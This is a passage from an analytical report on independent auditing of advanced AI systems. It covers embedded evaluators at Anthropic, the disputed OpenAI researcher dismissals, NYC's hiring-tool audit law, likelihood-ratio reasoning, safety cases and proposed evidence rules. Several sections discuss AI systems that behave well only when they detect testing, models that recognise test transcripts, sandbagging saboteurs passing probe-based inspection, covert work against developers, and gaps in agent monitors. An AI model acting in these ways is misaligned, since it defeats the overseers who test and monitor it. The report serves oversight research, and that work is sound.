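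Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to The Standard, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture was already Anthropic's partner, under a deal from December 2025 that includes a joint business group.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that the evaluator should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. Anthropic's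 payments do not necessarily breach the condition on rewards, because the letter allows a company to pay a fixed fee. But even a fixed fee gives the evaluator a reason to please the company, which can decline to renew the contract.

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. With pooled funding, a company could not punish an auditor simply by withholding its own fee. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, already refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It does accept free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

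On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work at its offices. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as the staff who assess risks from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. According to Clubic, the main exceptions are customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since METR may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

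Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it considers the cuts excessive, without revealing what they contain. METR's team has this freedom because it belongs to the highest of Anthropic's three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Named participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targeted investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Only with Anthropic's agreement | SecureBio |
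| 2 | Broader | Free, apart from redactions in the agreed categories | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Free, apart from redactions in the agreed categories | METR |

SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio needs Anthropic's agreement to publish, so a favourable review from it would deserve less weight than an equally favourable one from METR's team. Anthropic says that newer partners have less freedom until they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills, and it may later extend SecureBio's rights.

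The November assessment did not test the new terms. McCandlish wrote that it was separate from the embedded arrangement and had begun well before it. The assessment's own terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so the embedded team should be able to tell the public more in its reports, as long as Anthropic interprets the agreed categories narrowly.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave some unread. Readers of its reports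 should look for a list of what the team did not examine. Finding no problems in three training runs, for example, would be little evidence about a fourth.

### METR's own independence

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and because it came out of the same AI safety movement as many of them.

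The evidence on METR's independence from AI companies is mixed. METR discloses on its website that several companies, including Anthropic, give it access to their models and free use of them. It relies on this for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company could do it real harm by cutting it off. But METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less likely to need any one company's goodwill to survive.

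Shared beliefs are harder to rule out than payments. They could make METR's staff too ready to trust colleagues at Anthropic, or too ready to find evidence for the slowdown that Amodei has called for. The May review counts against the first suspicion. The November finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research fits the second, but according to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. A second auditor with different ties who examined the same evidence would address both suspicions better than assurances from either side. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

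An auditor must also protect what it learns. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably ask about such incidents before granting access, and would have less reason to refuse an auditor that gave a good answer.

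### Staff who speak to auditors

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to answer frankly. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

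Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Both statements appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

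OpenAI rejects this account, saying that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators and agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with those evaluators.

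The public statements do not establish which side is right. The dismissals could hinder an audit either way, because employees who cannot tell which conversations the company permits will probably say less. The three researchers reported that former colleagues were already saying less because of the dismissals. An auditor should therefore get a written rule, before interviews begin, on who may speak, about what, and how the company will object.

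OpenAI's work with METR did continue to produce public results. On 22 October, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in the system. In March, METR had reported similar findings about Anthropic's monitoring.

### What mandatory audits achieved in New York

Companies can refuse a voluntary audit or end one after it begins. New York City has made some audits mandatory since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the text published by American Legal Publishing. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

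Auditors must report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of unfair impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

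Few employers published anything. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the systematic search in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found only 13 different audit reports and 13 of the notices that candidates are supposed to receive. Employers that published nothing may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it entirely, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. A missing audit therefore cannot prove a violation, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

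By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry survey suggests that nearly all of them use software to track applicants. The city keeps no public register. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new report in 2024.

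The audits were often weak. About 75% of the reports used data from real candidates, but some pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool had worked at the company that posted the audit. Another 16% used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the candidates' scores at random, so they provided no evidence about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* traces such problems to the law's rules, which let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

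Missing data could also change the result. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was unknown, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x further applicants are of unknown group. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the example, 20 candidates of unknown sex could put the women's selection rate between 40/120 and 60/120. With the men's rate unchanged, the women's impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The 70% figure describes an extreme case, since the missing candidates would rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing candidates resembled the known ones, the share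 fell to 28%.

Compulsory publication did reveal some unfavourable results, as 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Auditors were less candid in their written conclusions. One gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, though they could not know whether it had done so privately.

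The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. That department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

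Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to search for violations on its own initiative or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified.

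New York's experience suggests that requiring employers to publish audit results is not enough. A better law would also define the evidence an auditor must see, and would require employers to register each audit and explain in writing why they consider a tool exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register and a standard format that includes the tool's version number. Without a version number, they could not tell whether a year-to-year change in a tool's results reflected a change in the tool.

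### Legal duties for developers of advanced models

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to companies that train the most advanced models. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, report how much outside evaluators helped assess those risks. A company can comply by reporting that none did. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so even an unaudited risk report is subject to some legal constraint.

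SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities or responsible people within the company about serious dangers. An outside evaluator is neither, so this protection may not cover conversations like those at issue in the OpenAI dismissals. An auditor in California shouldn't assume that the law protects the people it interviews.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, but companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the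 model. Experts the Commission appoints do not depend on the developer for their contract, which avoids the difficulty with Accenture.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law, does not yet impose any duties. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked. Thezvi considers it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, objects that Anthropic's draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The effect on auditing depends largely on whether a federal law would replace California's existing disclosure requirements with ones at least as demanding.

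Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers have signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. A company could therefore honour the accord with an arrangement like METR's or with one that lets the company approve every word the auditor publishes. A reader would have to check the terms of each audit to know which it had chosen.

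## Combining the evidence and handling challenges to it

The pharmacy may now have clean results from a probe and the painkiller test, and a favourable audit report. How reassuring these are depends on how often each would have been favourable even if the assistant had a fault, and on whether all three would miss the same fault.

### How much a clean result is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. To update an estimate, the examiner multiplies the odds by this ratio:

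new odds = old odds × P(evidence | fault) / P(evidence | no fault)

Odds are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, so a 5% chance is 5/95, or 0.053.

Suppose the pharmacy starts with a 5% chance that the assistant has a hidden fault. A test catches 60% of such faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. The assistant passes. A faulty assistant would pass 40% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, so the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.053 by this ratio gives 0.022, which is about a 2.2% chance of a fault. The assistant then passes a second, independent test that catches 50% of faults and has the same false alarm rate. The ratio for this test is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, and the chance of a fault falls to about 1.2%.

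The same calculation is easier to follow for 10,000 such assistants:

| Stage | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| Passed the first test | 200 | 9,025 | 2.2% |
| Passed both, if the tests are independent | 100 | 8,574 | 1.2% |
| Passed both, if the second catches only faults that the first also catches | 200 | 8,574 | 2.3% |

In the last row, the second clean result is worthless. It slightly raises the share of faulty assistants among those that pass, because the second test wrongly flags some sound assistants, while every faulty one that passed the first test also passes the second.

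An alarm would have been much stronger evidence than a pass. The likelihood ratio for an alarm on the first test is 0.60/0.05, or 12, which would raise the chance of a fault from 5% to 39%.

Two tests are likely to miss the same faults when they depend on the same thing. If the assistant can recognise a test, for example, it may pass any number of tests that are based only on its answers. An examiner can use planted faults to measure this overlap. If the first test misses 16 of 40 planted faults, the tests look roughly independent if the second catches about eight of those 16, but the second adds nothing if it catches none of them. If a tenth of all faults are undetectable by any available test, further testing cannot lower the chance of a fault below about 0.5%.

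These figures are less exact than they look. The starting estimate of 5% is a judgement, and a pharmacy that started at 20% would end at about 5% after the same two clean results. The catch rates are also uncertain because they come from planted faults, and success rates in AuditBench varied greatly with how the fault had been planted. An examiner should therefore report the ratio for each test and the evidence behind it, and let readers choose their own starting estimate.

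Audit evidence can change how much weight an inspection result deserves. Suppose a firm with a faulty assistant would give the examiner a different, sound model half the time. A faulty assistant would then appear to pass the first test about 68% of the time instead of 40%, and a clean result would lower the chance of a fault only to 3.6%, rather than 2.2%. Attestation that rules out the swap would bring the figure back to 2.2%, but would not by itself show whether the assistant is faulty.

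### Whether understanding the internals should decide

Even a good estimate doesn't settle whether the pharmacy should install the assistant. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that a model's internals can provide important evidence, but argue that understanding them shouldn't be the deciding condition for deployment.

They give two reasons. First, a model's ability varies between tasks that look alike, so permission should cover a particular use rather than the model in general. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond the AI's abilities. Second, societies have long relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Licensing a surgeon, for example, depends on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence,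 not on a theory of her brain.

Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions instead, which they call Verification Coverage. Applied to the pharmacy assistant, they might look like this:

| Condition | What it could mean for the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | The logs show that nearly all questions concern the medicines the firm approved it for |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check its answers, for example against the drug database |
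| Monitoring maturity | The firm samples live conversations and would notice if the advice got worse |
| Accountability clarity | A named organisation is responsible for the advice |
| Contestability | A customer who received bad advice can get an explanation and appeal |
| Revocation readiness | A written threshold triggers withdrawal, and a named person can order it |

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

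VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

The weakest condition therefore limits the overall score. If the firm has no procedure for withdrawing the assistant, excellent test results cannot make up for that. A score of 1 allows an institution to consider the deployment but doesn't oblige it to agree.

Unlike the minimum, likelihood ratios allow strong evidence on one test to outweigh weak evidence on another. The two methods are compatible because ratios combine evidence about one fact, such as whether the assistant has a fault, while the minimum combines the conditions for permission.

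The minimum rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues graded existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and each field had at least one condition graded low. If low means zero, none of the five would pass. Medicine is weak on monitoring. A review they cite found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. Either much current practice is unacceptable or the pass mark has to be lower, and the phrase "sufficiently documented" leaves that choice to the scorer. A firm could also score 1 for a monitoring plan that it follows badly, so an auditor would have to check that each procedure works.

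### Testing the 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues cite a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards a model detected internally and those it acted on as evidence that understanding a model does not amount to controlling it. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 400 medical messages, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. A probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The 53-point gap is the difference between 98.2 and 45.1.

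The two numbers measure different things, because AUROC covers every cut-off and 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at a single cut-off. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly, while the replies were correct for 70%, a gap of 26 points.

The scoring of the replies also made the gap look larger. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice to a care coordinator, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program, the share of hazards flagged rose to 72.9%, and the gap, calculated as before, fell to 25 points. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on the doctors' labels, while the model had only a short instruction.

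A gap probably remains, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Konrad and colleagues draw. Basu and colleagues mostly failed to correct the model by changing its activations, which is a good reason to doubt a safety plan that depends on such corrections. But verification requires only detection, and the model's activations seemed to contain information missing from its replies. Basu and colleagues themselves suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person.

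### Systems that behave well only when watched

The main case for requiring internal evidence is that tests and paperwork cannot expose a system that misbehaves only when it detects no checks. Such a system would pass the behavioural tests, and the firm's records of those passes would be accurate. The danger is plausible, since in a study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from those of ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting internals may be the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim, and that it is necessary wherever no other evidence is reliable.

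The surgeon comparison is also weaker for a system like this. A surgeon might behave better under observation too, but she can lose her licence and income. When an AI system fails, the firm faces the penalties, and it is unclear whether they would influence the system.

Yet inspection may not catch the faults that behavioural testing misses. In the UK government's sandbagging game, examiners with probes and full access to the activations still declared one of the two saboteurs fit for release. Suppose an inspection catches 20% of the faulty systems that pass every behavioural test, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. A clean result would lower the probability of a fault from 5% to only 4.2%. Requiring that inspection before deployment would provide little protection, and might reassure people more than it should.

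The choice therefore depends on whether anyone can check the system's outputs during use before they do harm. For the pharmacy assistant, ordinary program code can compare every recommended dose with the database, whatever the model's aims. An AI agent that writes security software is harder to check, and monitoring after release helps little because one hidden weakness could do great damage before anybody noticed. Deploying that agent should require evidence from internals, and if the available methods are too weak to provide it, the agent should not work unsupervised. The minimum rule leads to the same result, since a system whose outputs nobody can adequately check scores 0 for verifier strength.

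### Safety cases

A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence into one written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides this main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. It should also list defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a step in the argument. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as might happen if the system recommended an overdose. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though it may still be true, as when the examiner tested the wrong version of the system.

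Part of a safety case for the claim that the assistant will rarely recommend an overdose might read:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner tested the version on sale | Attestation records | The records do not cover the drug database |
| It rarely fails on customers' questions | 5,000 questions from the chat logs | The shop has since begun selling a stronger painkiller |
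| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | A comparison of test answers with live answers | The test questions came with instructions that customers never see |
| The dose filter stops most remaining errors | Attacks on the filter | The filter cannot read doses written as words |
| The firm would notice a failure and act | Incident records and a practice withdrawal | Nobody has authority to act at weekends |

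Setting the argument out like this lets critics challenge a particular step and lets readers see what depends on it. It also shows how quickly uncertainty adds up. If the main claim depends on all five smaller claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 75% to 95% if they are not.

The developer usually writes its own safety case and may stop looking too early for defeaters, the objections or evidence that would undermine the argument. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows why outsiders need to examine the argument as well as the conclusion.

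OpenAI adopted the approach in stages in 2026. On 28 September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

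OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. As with tests, the layers help most if they fail for different reasons. For example, two monitors that read a model's written reasoning would probably both miss a plan the model never wrote down.

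OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither is an outside examiner, and outsiders could look for defeaters that staff have missed. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

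This arrangement combines inspection with outside assessment, but the four sets of findings will not be fully independent. All four assessors depend on OpenAI for access, so they could all miss the same problems if its records were incomplete.

### Challenging an inspection

A developer or critic who disputes a finding can first ask whether someone else gets the same result. Basu and colleagues made their work fairly easy to repeat by using an open model and publishing their code, the model's outputs and the doctor-written cases. Nobody outside the firm can rerun a test on the pharmacy assistant without the firm's cooperation, so the examiner should save the prompts, settings and recorded activations, and agree in advance on a third party who may repeat the work.

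A result that others can repeat may still have a rival explanation. In the medical study, a doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients' records. A classifier that recognised only the source of a message, and understood no medicine, would have an AUROC of

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83

The probe's 0.98 is well above that, so the source can explain at most part of its success. The probe also scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. Much of the information may therefore be in the words themselves, and calling it the model's "knowledge" may be too generous. A critic could test both explanations by scoring the doctor-written cases separately and by training a classifier on the text alone.

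The same study shows why a critic should ask for random controls. In a second model, Steerling-8B, suppressing concepts associated with hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Both changes also made the model miss more than half of the 47 hazards it had correctly detected, so neither result is evidence that the chosen concepts mattered. Steering Qwen along a direction linked to correct answers did better, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards and losing 4 of 65 correct detections at the highest strength. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for the random control at that strength. At half that strength, the chosen direction produced a net gain of ten correct cases and a random direction produced a net loss of six, which suggests that the effect was real.

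A successful challenge often weakens a finding without reversing it. Suppose a critic shows that the first test's false positive rate is 20%, not 5%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 12 to 3, so an alarm would raise the probability of a fault from 5% to 14% instead of 39%. The examiner should publish the new figure and keep the finding.

### Challenging an audit

Critics of an audit usually question its scope, the auditor's interests or the records. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from one part of it. An auditor would make this error by testing the language model inside the pharmacy assistant without its filter and database, then declaring the product safe. The auditor could correct it by narrowing the conclusion or examining the missing parts.

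To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between the industry and auditing. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. A conflict of interest changes the likelihood ratio of a finding but does not make the finding false. A clean report from an auditor who hopes for more work from the company is weaker evidence than usual, while a report of a serious fault is stronger evidence because it goes against the auditor's interest.

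Missing records are harder to judge. Suppose 10% of firms with nothing to hide have lost the logs an auditor asks for, compared with 40% of firms that are hiding a fault. Lost logs are then four times as likely if the firm is hiding a fault, which raises a 5% chance of a hidden fault to 17%. That would justify further investigation but not an accusation. The auditor should agree with the firm beforehand on which records ought to exist. Otherwise the firm can say that it never kept them, and nobody can tell whether that is normal.

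### Expert evidence in US courts

A dispute over the pharmacy assistant could go to court, where a judge decides which technical evidence a jury may hear. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific testimony. The Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

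National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains four requirements derived from that case. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The side offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets all four.

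An examiner who counted overdose recommendations in a random sample could probably meet these requirements. An examiner who relied on a deception probe would have more trouble, because the probe's error rate depends heavily on the kind of lie and researchers still dispute what such probes detect.

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but cannot explain it. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to that output. This could matter for automated audits, since without it a party might submit an AI agent's report that a product is safe and leave the other side with nobody to question. It would not change the standard for a human examiner who testifies as an expert.

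The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal in May after mixed public comments. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note suggests asking:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
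- what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the opposing side has access to it

The note also takes a position close to a compromise in the open-box dispute. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But the party offering the result may overcome that finding by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system seldom errs.

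Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to seek comments on the revised draft until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published that month, put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away. When the experts met the committee on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

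More immediately, examiners who use AI in their own work may have to disclose their prompts in litigation. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

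The same article describes a Texas case in which an expert for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during questioning. In one request, the expert asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault. An examiner who directs an AI agent to audit a model should therefore save every instruction and avoid writing any that assume the answer.

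### Corrections, dissent and expiry

Most disputes never reach a judge, so the audit needs its own procedure for handling them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. Suppose the examiner counts 11 overdose recommendations in the 5,000 replies of the painkiller test, which would refute the firm's claim. The firm then proves that the examiner used an outdated leaflet for three of them and that those doses are within the current limit. Correcting this error legitimately lowers the count to eight and changes the verdict from "refuted" to "unproven". If the firm argued instead that the questions were unfair, the examiner could leave the verdict unchanged and publish the objection beside it.

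Corrections of this kind tend to favour the developer, which has reason to look for mistakes among the 11 failures but not for overdoses the examiner missed among the other 4,989 replies. Before changing the verdict, the examiner should also have someone recheck a random sample of those 4,989 replies against the current leaflets.

Examiners may also disagree. Konrad and colleagues want disagreements recorded in "named minority reports" when evaluators cannot reach consensus. If two examiners put the chance of a hidden fault at 1% and a third puts it at 20%, the average is about 7%, which none of them believes. The average also hides the most useful information, the third examiner's reasons for worrying. Dissenters should state their evidence and what further test would settle the matter. Naming them lets readers judge their expertise and interests, but an employee of the developer may need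 anonymity.

Even an undisputed conclusion eventually goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the review to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would periodically study slow-moving matters such as governance, review the system again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day.

Someone must still decide which changes to a system are large enough to invalidate its audit. If trivial corrections counted, audits would expire within days, but a firm that made the decision alone could call every update minor. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, addresses a similar problem in the US government, where agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. He proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require an agency to go through a new legal process when an update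 to a system effectively amends the rule the system applies. He would also have courts check whether agencies had audited their AI systems against set standards, instead of deferring to the agencies' expertise. To do this, a court would need to know whether the audit covered the current version of the system.

For the pharmacy assistant, a comparable trigger would be any update that could alter the advice covered by the claim, such as a new drug database but not a new colour for the chat window. Suppose two independent clean tests have reduced the chance of a hidden fault to 1.2%, and an update has a 3% chance of introducing a new one. The chance of a fault rises to about 4%, which reverses most of the reduction from the two tests.
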